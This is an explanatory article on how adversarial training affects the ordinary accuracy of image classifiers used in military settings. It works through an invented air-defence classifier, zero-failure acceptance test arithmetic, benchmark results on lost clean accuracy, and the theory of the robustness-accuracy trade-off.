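# Adversarial training, ordinary accuracy and the retesting of military AI models

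## What do the two kinds of test evidence claim about a military model?

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers search for changes to the training inputs that make the model fail, then adjust the model so that it gives the right answer on the changed inputs. The method comes from image recognition, where researchers found in the early 2010s that changes too small for a person to notice can make an accurate neural network mislabel an image. It is the best-known form of hardening, which means any change to a model that helps it resist deliberate attack. It matters to armed forces because an opponent has good reason to look for inputs that mislead a sensor or a targeting aid.

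Military models also go through ordinary testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the usual test for a model that learns from data. After the developers have fixed the model's settings and trained it for the last time, testers run it on data held in reserve and compute its performance. Where the government cannot query the model on its own, the guidebook also recommends tests for failures typical of machine learning, such as strong sensitivity to small changes in the input and poor worst-case performance.

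These activities produce evidence for two separate claims. The natural-reliability claim is that failures on ordinary inputs are rare enough. The adversarial claim is that the model withstands attacks within stated limits. Military engineering has long had to balance such concerns. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that military systems often had lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because protection from the enemy required sophisticated technology, while protection from the system's own faults required simple, conservative designs.

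An invented example shows the difference. An air-defence unit uses an image classifier to sort aerial vehicles by type. When the classifier labels an object as a hostile drone, the system shows the object to an operator, who decides whether to fire. One presentation is one vehicle crossing the sensor's view and receiving one label. The buyer requires the classifier to mislabel at most 1 in 1,000 ordinary presentations, and the developer must show this with 95% confidence.

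### Ordinary inputs and the acceptance test

Before anyone can count failures on ordinary inputs, someone has to say what is ordinary. Reliability engineers use the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions that the system will meet in use. For the air-defence classifier, the profile would cover how often small drones, helicopters and light aircraft appear, at what ranges, and in what weather and light. The failure probability is the chance that the classifier fails on one input drawn at random from that profile. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) defines it for classifiers as

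λ = ∫ I(x) · Op(x) dx

where x runs over all possible inputs, I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right, and Op(x) is the probability (strictly, the probability density) that x is the next input to arrive. An error on a common view of a common drone adds a lot to λ. An error on an image that almost never occurs adds almost nothing.

Nobody can evaluate this integral directly for a real classifier, so testers use sampled inputs. An acceptance test must show, with stated confidence, that the failure probability is below a limit. In the simplest form, the zero-failure test, testers draw n presentations at random from the profile and accept the model only if it gets all of them right.

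The required n follows from a short argument. If the true failure probability is p, the model passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The buyer wants a model this bad to slip through with a probability of at most α, which is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to α and solving for n gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, apply the same formula to software that estimates the age of customers at shop tills. At 95% confidence, they need about 60 trials for a failure probability below 1 in 20, and about 1,500 for one below 1 in 500.

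For the air-defence classifier, p is 0.001. The two logarithms are −2.9957 and −0.0010005, and their ratio is 2,994.2, so the test requires 2,995 trials with no failures. A limit of 1 in 100 would require only 299. The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many trials.

The 95% describes the test procedure. A model that fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 presentations would pass about one time in twenty, and a worse model would pass less often. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model is good enough. Estimating that probability requires some prior belief about the model, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how little a clean record adds when that belief is weak. For an observer who starts from near-complete ignorance, a program that has run 1,000 hours without a failure has only an even chance of running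 another 1,000 without one.

A model that meets the requirement can also fail the test. A classifier with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 presentations, half the rate the requirement allows, would get through 2,995 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes a true failure probability of around half the limit and uses power analysis, the standard method for choosing a sample size, to find how many random test cases would support the claim.

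The formula holds only if the trials are independent, the sample represents the operational profile, and the model stays the same throughout.

Independence is the easiest of these to lose without noticing. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, count each invocation of a classifier as one trial, rather than each camera or lidar reading. They warn that even successive invocations may be coupled, so independence is "only approximate, at best". A camera that follows one drone for ten seconds at 30 frames a second yields 300 images, so ten such tracks yield 3,000, more than the required 2,995. But those images are closer to ten trials, because the drone, the background and the light barely change within a track. The example therefore counts presentations rather than frames.

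A test set can be representative only if testers know the profile, which *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) lists as an explicit assumption of this kind of assessment, along with the need for a large number of samples. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out more generally that reliability belongs to a product working in a particular environment, and that testers had no method for converting a figure for one environment into a figure for another. The problem is worse for defence than for most buyers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a federally funded research centre that advises Pentagon evaluators, observed that the true distribution of inputs in contested settings is often unknown, so any test set contains assumptions about it. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call the formula an empirical rule of thumb in their own work because their test samples do not all have the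 same chance of failure. This concern applies to hand-picked test sets. If testers draw at random from the profile, the formula still holds, because p is then the average over easy and hard inputs.

A fixed model means fixed weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and a fixed decision threshold. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set the threshold after seeing the test results, and acknowledge that this can make reliability look better than if they had chosen it in advance. MIT Lincoln Laboratory similarly advises that once developers use a test set to tune anything, that set counts as training data and any later estimate from it is biased.

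The buyer's requirement also counts every wrong label as the same kind of failure, whether the classifier labels an airliner as a hostile drone or a hostile drone as a bird. Salako and Muhammad show that records which do not separate false alarms from misses can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. A buyer who minds one kind of error more than the other needs a separate limit and a separate count of trials for it.

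### Attacks and the search for the worst input

An adversarial claim starts from a threat model, which states the limits assumed for an attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. An attacker facing the air-defence classifier might want a hostile drone labelled as a bird. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, since it is not reasonable to count on secrecy. Researchers usually define capability by a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest alteration to an input that the threat model allows. If the budget applies to each pixel separately, the attacker may brighten or darken every pixel by up to ε.

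Real opponents are more likely to repaint an airframe than to adjust pixel values inside a sensor, and Carlini and colleagues concede that pixel budgets match real threats poorly. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails under small pixel changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too, although success under small changes proves much less. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in machines that act in the world, adds that attack success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and can't be compared directly across different ones. A claim that a classifier "resists adversarial attack" is therefore almost meaningless if it specifies neither the budget nor what the attacker knows.

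Two measures of accuracy go with the two claims. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it still gets right under a specified attack, and it depends heavily on the attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports results for a network hardened on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. The network's clean accuracy was 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% against an attack that altered each image in a single step, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack.

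These attacks all used the same weights, images and budget, and only the search for harmful alterations improved. So a robust accuracy score is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best attack that the threat model permits. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because a defender has to show that no permitted attack works, while testers can report only that the attacks they tried did not work. Testers can put a confidence interval on the share of inputs that survive a named attack, but adding more inputs doesn't extend that interval to attacks nobody has tried.

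The 2,995 failure-free presentations give the buyer almost no evidence of how the model would perform in an attack test. The acceptance test weights each input by how often it occurs, whereas an attacker picks the input. The altered images that would fool the classifier hardly ever turn up by chance, so they add next to nothing to λ. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker who can find the failing input can use it every time. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), one of the works that brought the problem to light, offered a possible explanation of how a network could generalise well and still be so easy to fool. The fooling inputs might be so improbable that a test set rarely or never contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies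 near virtually every test case.

Later experiments bear this out, at least for small images. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a median test accuracy of 95.8%. A simple attack found an alteration that fooled the network for about 90% of the test images. The researchers then applied 2,000 random alterations to each of these vulnerable images, each up to twice the size of the one that had fooled the network. Only 0.17% of the images were misclassified under at least one of the 2,000. That figure was still below 3% when the random alterations were up to five times the size of the successful one, and reached about 41% when they were up to ten times the size.

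Part of the reason is geometry. Take an image with d pixel values, and suppose that the boundary between two labels is flat and passes at distance s from it. Sutton and colleagues prove that a random alteration, drawn evenly from a ball of radius r around the image, crosses the boundary with a probability of at most

½ · (1 − s²/r²)^(d/2)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so when r is twice s, the bound is roughly 1 in 10¹⁹². It is this small because the direction that leads across the boundary is one among thousands, and a random step is spread over all of them. The measured failure rates are far above this bound, so presumably either real boundaries are not flat at that scale or the attack did not always find the nearest fooling image. In either case, testers cannot turn the acceptance test into an attack test by adding random noise.

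Robust accuracy sets a minimum for clean accuracy, but in practice that minimum is too low to be useful. An attacker may always submit an image unaltered, so robust accuracy against the best attack can never exceed clean accuracy. A model that no permitted attack could fool would also be right on every ordinary input in the sample. But a robust accuracy of 45.8% guarantees only that clean accuracy is at least 45.8%, which doesn't help a buyer who needs 99.9%. MIT Lincoln Laboratory therefore recommends that evaluators report performance under both average and worst-case alterations.

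### Adversarial training as two nested problems

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the correct one. Adversarial training changes what goes into the average. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and L is the loss. S is the set of alterations that the threat model allows, for example every change of at most ε per pixel, and δ is one alteration from that set. E is the average over the training distribution. The inner problem (max) is the attack, which finds the allowed alteration that gives the highest loss for given weights. The outer problem (min) is the defence, which finds weights that keep this highest loss as low as possible on average.

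In each training step, the training program takes a small batch of labelled images and attacks it. It first gives each image a random alteration within the budget. It then computes how the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel goes outside the budget, the program moves it back to the edge. It repeats this process several times; Mądry and colleagues used seven repetitions on CIFAR-10, with moves of 2 and a budget of 8. The program then computes the loss on the altered images, using their correct labels, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed, and the old worst alterations may no longer be the worst.

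The inner search is only approximate, so the procedure has no strict guarantee. A classical theorem shows that a weight change computed at the true worst alteration reduces the worst-case loss, but it assumes that the function is smoother than a neural network and that the search has found the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments instead. The loss on attacked images fell consistently during training, and the resulting networks resisted a wide range of other attacks.

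This form of training uses ordinary images mainly as starting points for attacks. Some versions also mix unaltered images into the batches, but their goal still differs from that of the original training. Hardening a model on a full training set usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this loss even with mixed batches. The Department of Defense guidebook says more generally that developers can change what they optimise to improve worst-case performance at the expense of average performance.

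The air-defence classifier passed its acceptance test with no wrong labels in 2,995 presentations. A test team then attacked it within an agreed budget and changed its label on most of the images they tried. In response, the developers hardened it with adversarial training, starting from the accepted weights.

Those 2,995 trials measured the failure probability of the old weights, and nothing in the training formula requires the new weights to give the same answers on unaltered images. Littlewood and Strigini described an equivalent problem with repaired software. They wrote that a bad fix can raise the failure rate without limit, and that the only way they could see to gain confidence in a fix was to run the program for a long time without seeing a failure arise from it. Some of the earlier test results may still hold for the new weights, but others will not. In the meantime, the unit has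 a classifier that should be harder to fool, but nobody has measured its failure probability on ordinary presentations to the standard the buyer set.

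## How much ordinary accuracy does adversarial training cost?

On public image benchmarks, hardened classifiers usually score several percentage points lower on ordinary images than comparable classifiers without hardening. On harder tasks the loss can reach about 20 points. Readers can easily miss this loss because researchers who propose a new hardening method normally report the hardened model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the same network's accuracy without hardening.

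*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tried to supply the missing figure for lost accuracy, using 186 hardened models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. For each model, Bunzel subtracted the accuracy of an unhardened reference model from the hardened model's accuracy on ordinary images. A gap of −5 means the hardened model gets five fewer ordinary images right in every hundred than the reference model.

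The size of the gap depends heavily on which score the hardened model is compared with. Bunzel used the best and the median published scores for each dataset, the median of the ten best, the best score available by the year the hardened model appeared, and a standard score for the same network architecture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in about 1,000 classes, the mean gap is 17.9 points against the best published model but 9.5 against the median one. Comparing networks with the same architecture comes closest to isolating the effect of hardening, because a modest network trails the best published model for many other reasons.

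Three of the leaderboard's four tracks use a per-pixel budget. The fourth limits the combined change over the whole image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed 0.5. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Hardened models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean gap to best published model | Mean gap to matched architecture | Direct matches only |
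|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 per image | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, 8 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, 4 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 (30 models) |

The last column relies on published scores, but Bunzel could match only 90 of the models to a score for exactly the same architecture. Bunzel used a related network's score for another 94 and found no match for two.

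The accuracy loss also varies widely between models. On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel budget, the gap to the matched architecture ranges from 0.1 to 15.8 points, and one ImageNet model lost 20.5 points. A developer therefore cannot predict a particular model's accuracy loss from the average for its track.

The most robust model in each track has higher clean accuracy than the track's average, but still falls short of the best published model. On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel budget, its clean accuracy is 93.6%, its robust accuracy is 75.3%, and the shortfall in clean accuracy is 5.9 points. On ImageNet the corresponding figures are 78.8%, 62.1% and 12.2 points. On CIFAR-100 they are 75.1%, 44.8% and 21.0 points, and on CIFAR-10 with the whole-image budget they are 95.5%, 87.3% and 4.0 points. More robust models on the leaderboard often have higher clean accuracy too. The ten most robust models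 on CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel budget average 93.7%, against 87.5% for the whole track. Better methods and larger networks can improve both scores, but a developer who hardens a given network should still expect to lose clean accuracy.

Bunzel reports two adversarially trained models that beat their matched baselines, one by 0.40 points on CIFAR-10 with the whole-image budget and the other by 0.39 points on ImageNet. The study also puts the most robust model in that CIFAR-10 track 0.17 points above its baseline, so there must be at least three. These exceptions are weaker than they look. Every model in the CIFAR-10 track with a direct match fell short of its baseline by at least 0.84 points, so the two that came out ahead were compared with stand-in baselines. The ImageNet model did beat a direct match, but where Bunzel took ImageNet baselines from torchvision, a software library, they came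 from the original training recipes rather than the improved ones, which favours the adversarially trained models.

*VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint, and its CIFAR-100 result appears to contain an error. Bunzel reports that the most robust CIFAR-100 model scores 75.13%, 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, the same score that the study uses for this stand-in network on CIFAR-10, a much easier dataset. A similar unhardened network reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the loss 5.6 points. If the same mistake affects the other models with this stand-in, the mean gap of 17.5 points is too large. The direct-match figure of 14.0 points avoids the problem but is based on only ten models.

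The stand-ins can also make the loss look too small. On CIFAR-10, the baseline for one very large network is 95.34%, lower than the 96.0% that Bunzel lists for a much smaller network of the same family. Some captions also contradict the tables. One lists every hardened CIFAR-10 model at or below 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%. The tables agree with the running text, so the captions are probably wrong. The newest hardened model in the study dates from 2024. The mean clean accuracy of hardened ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024, so newer methods may well reduce clean accuracy by less than these averages suggest.

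### The effect of budget, classes and training data

Bunzel's baselines come from many sources, so the study cannot isolate the effect of hardening. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, provide a more controlled comparison. They used two networks, ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10, and three datasets. For each combination, they trained one model without attacks and four with attacks, at per-pixel budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The table gives the resulting losses in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

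| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy, unhardened | Loss at budget 1 | Loss at budget 2 | Loss at budget 4 | Loss at budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.1% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.6 | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 95.4% | 0.7 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 75.4% | 5.6 | 9.3 | 14.3 | 19.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.4% | 3.8 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 18.1 |
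| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 60.4% | 0.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | WideResNet-28-10 | 69.8% | 0.8 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 10.0 |

The loss of ordinary accuracy grows with the budget in every row. A small budget can be worthwhile if the threat model is that narrow. On CIFAR-10, training ResNet-18 at a budget of 1 lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points and raised accuracy under attacks of that size from 57.9% to 86.8%. But the same model's accuracy was only 20.5% against attacks with a budget of 8, compared with 43.1% for the model trained at 8. The choice of threat model therefore largely determines how much ordinary accuracy the developers will give up.

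The number of classes seems to matter too, but these datasets do not isolate its effect. At a budget of 8, each network lost roughly twice as many points on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, but since both datasets have 50,000 training images, it also has a tenth as many images per class. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and, like CIFAR-100, 500 training images per class, yet the networks lost less on it at every budget. One possible reason is that they started with only 60% to 70% accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, and so had fewer correct answers to lose.

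In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ding and Wang (2026) studied a case closer to the air-defence example, because they also hardened networks that were already trained. They used a budget of 8. Their main network was ViT-B, a vision transformer with about 85 million weights, and each test set held 10,000 images. Clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.0% on CIFAR-10, from 86.1% to 64.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.9% to 58.8% on Tiny-ImageNet. The drop was about 22 points on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which does not fit the pattern in Hou and Liu's results. A buyer therefore cannot predict the likely loss from the number of classes.

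Wang and colleagues also tested whether developers could preserve clean accuracy by changing fewer weights. They retrained only the 3.6% of weights that adversarial training affected most. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.6%, compared with 85.0% when they retrained all the weights. LoRA, a common shortcut that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, reached only 79.5%. So the share of weights a developer changes is a poor guide to how much the model's ordinary performance will change.

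The training objective made a larger difference. When all weights were trainable, the MART variant, which gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong, reached 75.9% clean accuracy and 44.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The TRADES variant, which explicitly balances clean and robust performance, reached 86.2% and 41.4%. The two models share an architecture, a dataset and a budget, but their clean accuracies differ by more than 10 points. A buyer told only that developers "applied adversarial training at a budget of 8" therefore learns little about how much clean accuracy the model lost.

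There is less evidence on the effect of the amount of training data. About a quarter of the hardened CIFAR models in *VanillaBench* used extra data, but Bunzel does not report a separate gap for them. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which additional unlabelled images improved the balance between clean and robust accuracy. The mix of data matters too. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, observed that training on attacked images alone might reduce clean accuracy. None of these comparisons varies the quantity of data while holding everything else fixed, so they cannot show how much of the lost accuracy an armed force could recover by collecting more images.

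### Aerial images, radar and video

Small photographs of cats and lorries are very different from the data an air-defence sensor collects. There is evidence from more relevant sensors, but much of it lacks the same model's accuracy on unaltered inputs before adversarial training, and some of the test sets are very small.

The most direct comparison comes from Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*. They studied a detector that finds cars in images from a fixed camera above a side street. The attacker fixes a printed, patterned patch to a car's roof so that the detector misses the car. The researchers used 780 images for training and 63 for testing. On cars without patches, the detector's average confidence was 0.96 after ordinary training on the site's images and 0.92 in the hardened version. Average precision, which measures how well the confidence scores separate cars from everything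 else, was 1.00 for both. Against a patch designed with knowledge of the defence, hardening raised average confidence from 0.14 to 0.62, where the usual threshold for a detection is 0.50. Against real printed patches made without that knowledge, hardening raised average confidence from 0.38 to 0.75.

This defence, which appears to reduce ordinary accuracy very little, is not adversarial training. The researchers blacked out the backgrounds of training images and put patches of random pixels on the cars, without searching for patterns that would fool the detector. They also tried adversarial training on the same task, which they describe as highly unstable, with bad results in every setting, but they give no figures. They cite an earlier attempt to harden a detector, in which its clean score fell by 36%.

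The sample is also too small to establish that the cost is negligible. Even if the 63 test images were independent and the detector made no errors, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure probability is below about 4.6%. The images are not independent, because they come from one video feed of one street. In a second test, on drone images of a car park, average clean confidence fell by a similar amount, from 0.94 to 0.90. But under motion blur, Wang and colleagues found that the side-street detectors' average confidence on cars without patches was 0.95 for the ordinary version and 0.65 for the hardened one. The scores varied enough that the hardened detector probably missed some of those cars. A test on clear images will not reveal losses that appear only in certain conditions, which are a separate problem from the average loss.

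A large share of background pixels can also hide a loss of accuracy. Halmosi and colleagues tested segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image, on a standard set of everyday photographs. Hardening lowered the clean accuracy of the smaller of two models from 93.10% to 92.75%, a loss of 0.35 points. When they excluded background pixels, the same model's accuracy fell from 88.21% to 86.39%, or 1.82 points, about five times as much. Aerial images are often mostly sky or ground, so a score that counts every pixel could barely change after hardening even if the model got worse at labeling the objects that matter.

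The benchmark closest to a military task is MSTAR, a set of radar images of military ground vehicles that American defence research agencies produced for target recognition. In *ARMOR*, a separate project from the car detector of the same name, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) adversarially trained three networks on 2,747 MSTAR images with a budget of 8 and tested them on 2,425. Their clean accuracies were 97.6%, 94.8% and 92.3%, and their robust accuracies were between 75% and 84%. Without scores for the same networks trained in the ordinary way, these figures do not show how much clean accuracy was lost through hardening. *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026) reports 99.05% accuracy for an unhardened classifier on MSTAR, which is 1.5 to 6.8 points higher. But that classifier is of a different type and had to distinguish eight classes instead of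 ten, so the difference is at best a rough indication of the loss.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also trained the networks on radar images of ships, with 500 training images and 4,006 test images in five classes. The best clean accuracy was 54.5%. The researchers attribute the low scores to a difficult dataset with very uneven class sizes, but there is again no unhardened baseline, so the effect of hardening can't be separated from the difficulty of the task. In a result relevant to military hardware, compressing one of the hardened MSTAR networks to run on a small processor lowered its clean accuracy by another 0.7 points.

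Hyperspectral images, which are common in remote sensing, record many narrow bands of light. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models' errors on these images concentrate in one dominant class. An average drop in accuracy would hide this pattern.

Results on surveillance video are the clearest reason not to apply one sensor's budget to another. *FrameShield* (Nafez, Vasei and colleagues, 2025) hardened a system that looks for abnormal events, and scored it by the probability that it ranks a random abnormal frame above a random normal one, so chance is 50%. On ordinary video from five datasets, the system scored 1.6 points below the best unhardened rival on one dataset and 7.8 to 8.6 points below on the other four. The rivals are different systems, so hardening may not account for the whole gap. The researchers call the loss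 a "slight reduction" and consider it acceptable in exchange for much better performance under attack.

They achieved this with a budget of only 0.5 per pixel. When Nafez and colleagues trained at budgets of 1 and 2, detection on ordinary video fell almost to chance. Hou and Liu's image classifiers lost only between 0.2 and 5.6 points at a budget of 1. The results differ probably because a video clip of 100 frames has millions of pixel values, so even a small budget per pixel allows a large change overall, and training becomes unstable.

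### A loss of one point in the running example

The buyer's limit of 1 in 1,000 for the air-defence classifier allows a loss of 0.1 percentage points, so a loss of one point is ten times the allowed amount.

Suppose the accepted model's true failure rate was 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%. If hardening lowers clean accuracy by one point, the failure rate rises to 1.05%, and a repeat of the 2,995-presentation test would produce about 31 errors on average. A loss of 0.05 points would raise the failure rate to 0.1% and use up the remaining margin. All but one of the average losses in the tables above are close to one point or larger, and the smallest, 0.2 points, is four times that margin.

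A very accurate classifier might lose fewer points than these benchmark models did, because hardening might multiply the failure rate, in which case a model with few errors would gain few new ones. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1 raised WideResNet-28-10's error rate from 4.6% to 5.3%, an increase of 15%. The same proportional increase would take the air-defence classifier's error rate from 0.05% to about 0.058%, well within the limit. A budget of 8 roughly tripled the network's error rate, and the same change would take the classifier's to about 0.15%, over the limit.

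The benchmark results give some reason to doubt that the multiplier would stay the same at lower error rates, because it was largest where the network had been most accurate. At a budget of 8, ResNet-18's error rate rose by a factor of 1.2 on Tiny-ImageNet (from 39.6%), 1.8 on CIFAR-100 (from 24.6%) and 3.2 on CIFAR-10 (from 4.9%). The ViT-B results of Wang, Ding and Wang follow the same order, with a factor of 4.0 on CIFAR-10. Three datasets that also differ in other ways cannot establish a trend, much less one that extends to error rates about a hundred times lower. But they offer no support for assuming that an excellent classifier's error rate would rise by only a small proportion.

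Benchmarks of this kind cannot settle the question, because the errors they measure are too common and their test sets are too small. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the per-pixel budget gets 6.4% of ordinary images wrong, 64 times the buyer's limit of 0.1%. Even the best unhardened model in *VanillaBench* gets 0.5% wrong, five times the limit. At an error rate of 6.4%, a test on 10,000 images has a sampling uncertainty of about plus or minus half a percentage point, which is also five times the limit. MSTAR's test set is smaller still, with 2,425 images. A hardened radar model that labelled them all correctly would still be 570 trials short of the buyer's requirement, even if every image were an independent draw from the operational profile.

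## Why does it cost accuracy, and is the loss unavoidable?

Researchers disagree about why hardened models lose ordinary accuracy. Some think that certain patterns in the data help a model with ordinary inputs but also give an attacker something to exploit, so a model that ignores them makes more ordinary errors. Others think that an accurate and robust model exists for most image tasks, and that developers lack the data or the training methods to find it. The answer affects what a buyer can ask for. If the first view is right, it may be impossible for any developer to meet both a strict limit on ordinary errors and a strict robustness requirement, but if the second is right, a developer with more data or better training methods might.

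### A conflict built into the data

Tsipras and colleagues argued for an inherent conflict by using an artificial task simple enough to analyse exactly. A classifier has to recover a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, from one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on a small number η when y is +1 and on −η when y is −1.

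Suppose p is 0.95, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. One weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But averaging 10,000 of them reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, which puts the centre of the average's distribution three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The average then has the right sign about 99.9% of the time, so a classifier that follows it is more accurate than one that follows the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time.

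An attacker might be able to change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. That is far too little to flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. But it is enough to move the centre of every weak feature past zero towards the wrong label, from 0.03 to −0.03 when y = +1. The average of the weak features then has the wrong sign about 99.9% of the time, so the classifier that follows it is almost always wrong.

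No cleverer way of combining the features avoids the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean accuracy on this task is at least 1 − δ, then its robust accuracy against an attacker with a budget of at least 2η is at most

δ · p / (1 − p)

Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy because attacked inputs look exactly like some ordinary inputs from the other class. In ordinary data, the strong feature points away from the true label 5% of the time, while the weak features as a group still point towards it. Under attack, the strong feature points towards the true label 95% of the time, but the weak features point away. In both cases the strong feature contradicts the weak ones, so the classifier cannot distinguish between them.

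With δ at 1%, the classifier can be wrong on at most 1% of ordinary inputs. Contradictory inputs make up 5% of ordinary data, so it can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of them. Under attack, contradictory inputs make up 95% of the data, and the classifier gets them right only when it follows the strong feature. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 1/5, or 19%. At 96% ordinary accuracy, the cap rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% ordinary accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

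The higher the required clean accuracy, the lower the cap on robust accuracy. If the air-defence classifier's data had this structure, with p at 0.95, a clean accuracy of 99.9% would cap its robust accuracy at 1.9%. For the cap to reach even 50% at that clean accuracy, the strong feature alone would have to be right 99.8% of the time. More training data would not raise the cap, because the theorem covers every possible classifier, including one built with perfect knowledge of the distribution.

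The weak features in this task are fragile features, which predict the label on ordinary inputs but can be reversed by an attacker within the budget. In real images, they might be faint regularities in texture that no person would notice. In their work on sparse fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues credit Ilyas and colleagues with tracing the conflict to features of this kind. Ordinary training leads a model to use them because any pattern that predicts the label lowers the average loss. Under adversarial training, relying on them no longer lowers the loss, so the model loses the accuracy they provided.

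Tsipras and colleagues looked for this mechanism by training linear classifiers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ordinary training gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while adversarial training gave weight only to the stronger ones. The researchers also produced a robust classifier without attacks, by using ordinary training on the strongly predictive features alone. As they added weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. This supports the mechanism, but only for a very simple model on an easy task.

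People recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by tiny pixel changes, which suggests that a classifier could do both. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle patterns that people ignore. If so, models may be able to meet an error limit of 1 in 1,000 on some tasks only by using those patterns.

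### A weight that trades one accuracy for the other

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method around the conflict and called it TRADES. They split a model's errors under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of ordinary inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two labels that an attacker can push them across. TRADES has a term for each:

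min over f of E [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f is the model, x is an ordinary input with label y, x′ is any altered version of x within the budget, and L is the loss. The first term is small when the model labels ordinary inputs correctly. The second is small when the model's output hardly changes under attack, even if that output is wrong. β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, is the weight on the second term.

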